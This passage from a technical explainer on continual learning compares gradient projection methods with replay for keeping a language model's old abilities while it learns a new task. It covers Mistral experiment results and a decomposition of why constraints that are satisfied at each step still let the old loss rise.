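OPLoRA failed for a different reason. Almost none of its update leaked into the directions it protected, but those directions came from the original model, before it had learned to classify news or sentiment in this format. The method therefore didn't protect the later learning that the test measured. A developer could recalculate the directions after each task, but that would leave less room for new learning.

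### Projection before and after the optimiser

Ma and colleagues examined projection more closely in the experiment in which Mistral learned to label sentiment with arbitrary codes. They recalculated the gradient on the old questions at every step, using 48 stored examples. Some runs used a single constraint for all 48, and others used a separate constraint for each kind of old question.

The researchers also varied when they applied the projection. Adam, the optimiser, rescales each update using running averages of recent gradients. They projected either the gradient before it entered Adam or the weight change that Adam produced. The table shows the percentage of exact answers to old questions and accuracy on the new task, averaged over eight runs.

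| Training | Original old questions | Further old questions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.4 | 3.7 | 92.4 |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
| Separate constraints, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 | 93.6 |
| Separate constraints, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| 10% replay | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |

Projecting the gradient before Adam preserved far more than projecting the update after Adam, even though only the second method guarantees that the actual change to the weights satisfies the constraint. When projection comes first, Adam can rescale the gradient into a direction that violates the constraint. A plausible explanation for the result is that projecting first keeps the conflicting part of the gradient out of Adam's running averages, so it does not return in later steps. The experiment does not test this explanation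 separately.

Projection also caused a large temporary loss, so stopping training early would have given a much worse result than the final score suggests. With one constraint before Adam, accuracy on the original questions fell to 29.9% after 16 updates and was still 37.0% after 64, halfway through the run, before recovering to 97.8% by the end. Replay was at 91.3% after 16 updates and 95.1% after 64.

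### Why satisfied constraints still fail

A saved gradient that has gone out of date, as in the earlier example, is only one reason why training can satisfy the constraint at every step and still ruin old abilities. Let $u$ be the change to the weights in one step and $h$ the old gradient that the method saved. Let $g_{\text{probe}}$ be the current gradient on the stored examples and $g_{\text{old}}$ the current gradient on the whole old domain. Ma and colleagues split the change in the old loss into four parts:

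$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} = h^\top u + (g_{\text{probe}} - h)^\top u + (g_{\text{old}} - g_{\text{probe}})^\top u + r.$$

Projection guarantees only that $h^\top u$ is not positive. The other terms can each raise the old loss:

- The second term is the error from a stale gradient. Recalculating $h$ at every step removes it.
- The third term is the error from unrepresentative examples. Storing more varied examples reduces it.
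- The last term, $r$, comes from the size of the step. A gradient describes the slope at one point, but the old loss can curve upwards before the step ends.

With the old loss $\tfrac12(x^2+z^2)$, for example, a step from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.1)$ raises the loss by 0.005, even though the step is at right angles to an up-to-date, representative gradient. Many such steps can raise the loss substantially.

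Ma and colleagues measured these terms in earlier runs that applied the projection after Adam, using 12 stored examples and a fresh gradient at every step. Over all of training, the constrained term lowered the loss on a small set of old questions by 0.52. Unrepresentative examples raised it by 0.46 and finite steps by 0.33, so the loss rose by 0.27 overall. Stale gradients added almost no error.

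Storing 48 examples kept the loss on the small set roughly constant, but the model still got only 4.35% of its old answers right, and its loss on a broader test rose by 0.32. A steady average loss can hide damage to individual answers, because an exact answer requires every token to be right. If the correct token's logit is 1 higher than the next best, the model is certain to keep choosing that token only if every logit changes by less than 0.5. Constraining the average gradient does not keep the changes that small for each token.

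In the same measurements, errors from stale gradients, unrepresentative examples and finite steps added about 5.2 to the old loss over a replay run, far more than in the projection runs. But the remaining term lowered the old loss by 6.7, so it fell by about 1.6 overall. Replay can make up for these errors because it keeps training the model on old answers, while a constraint is only meant to prevent them.
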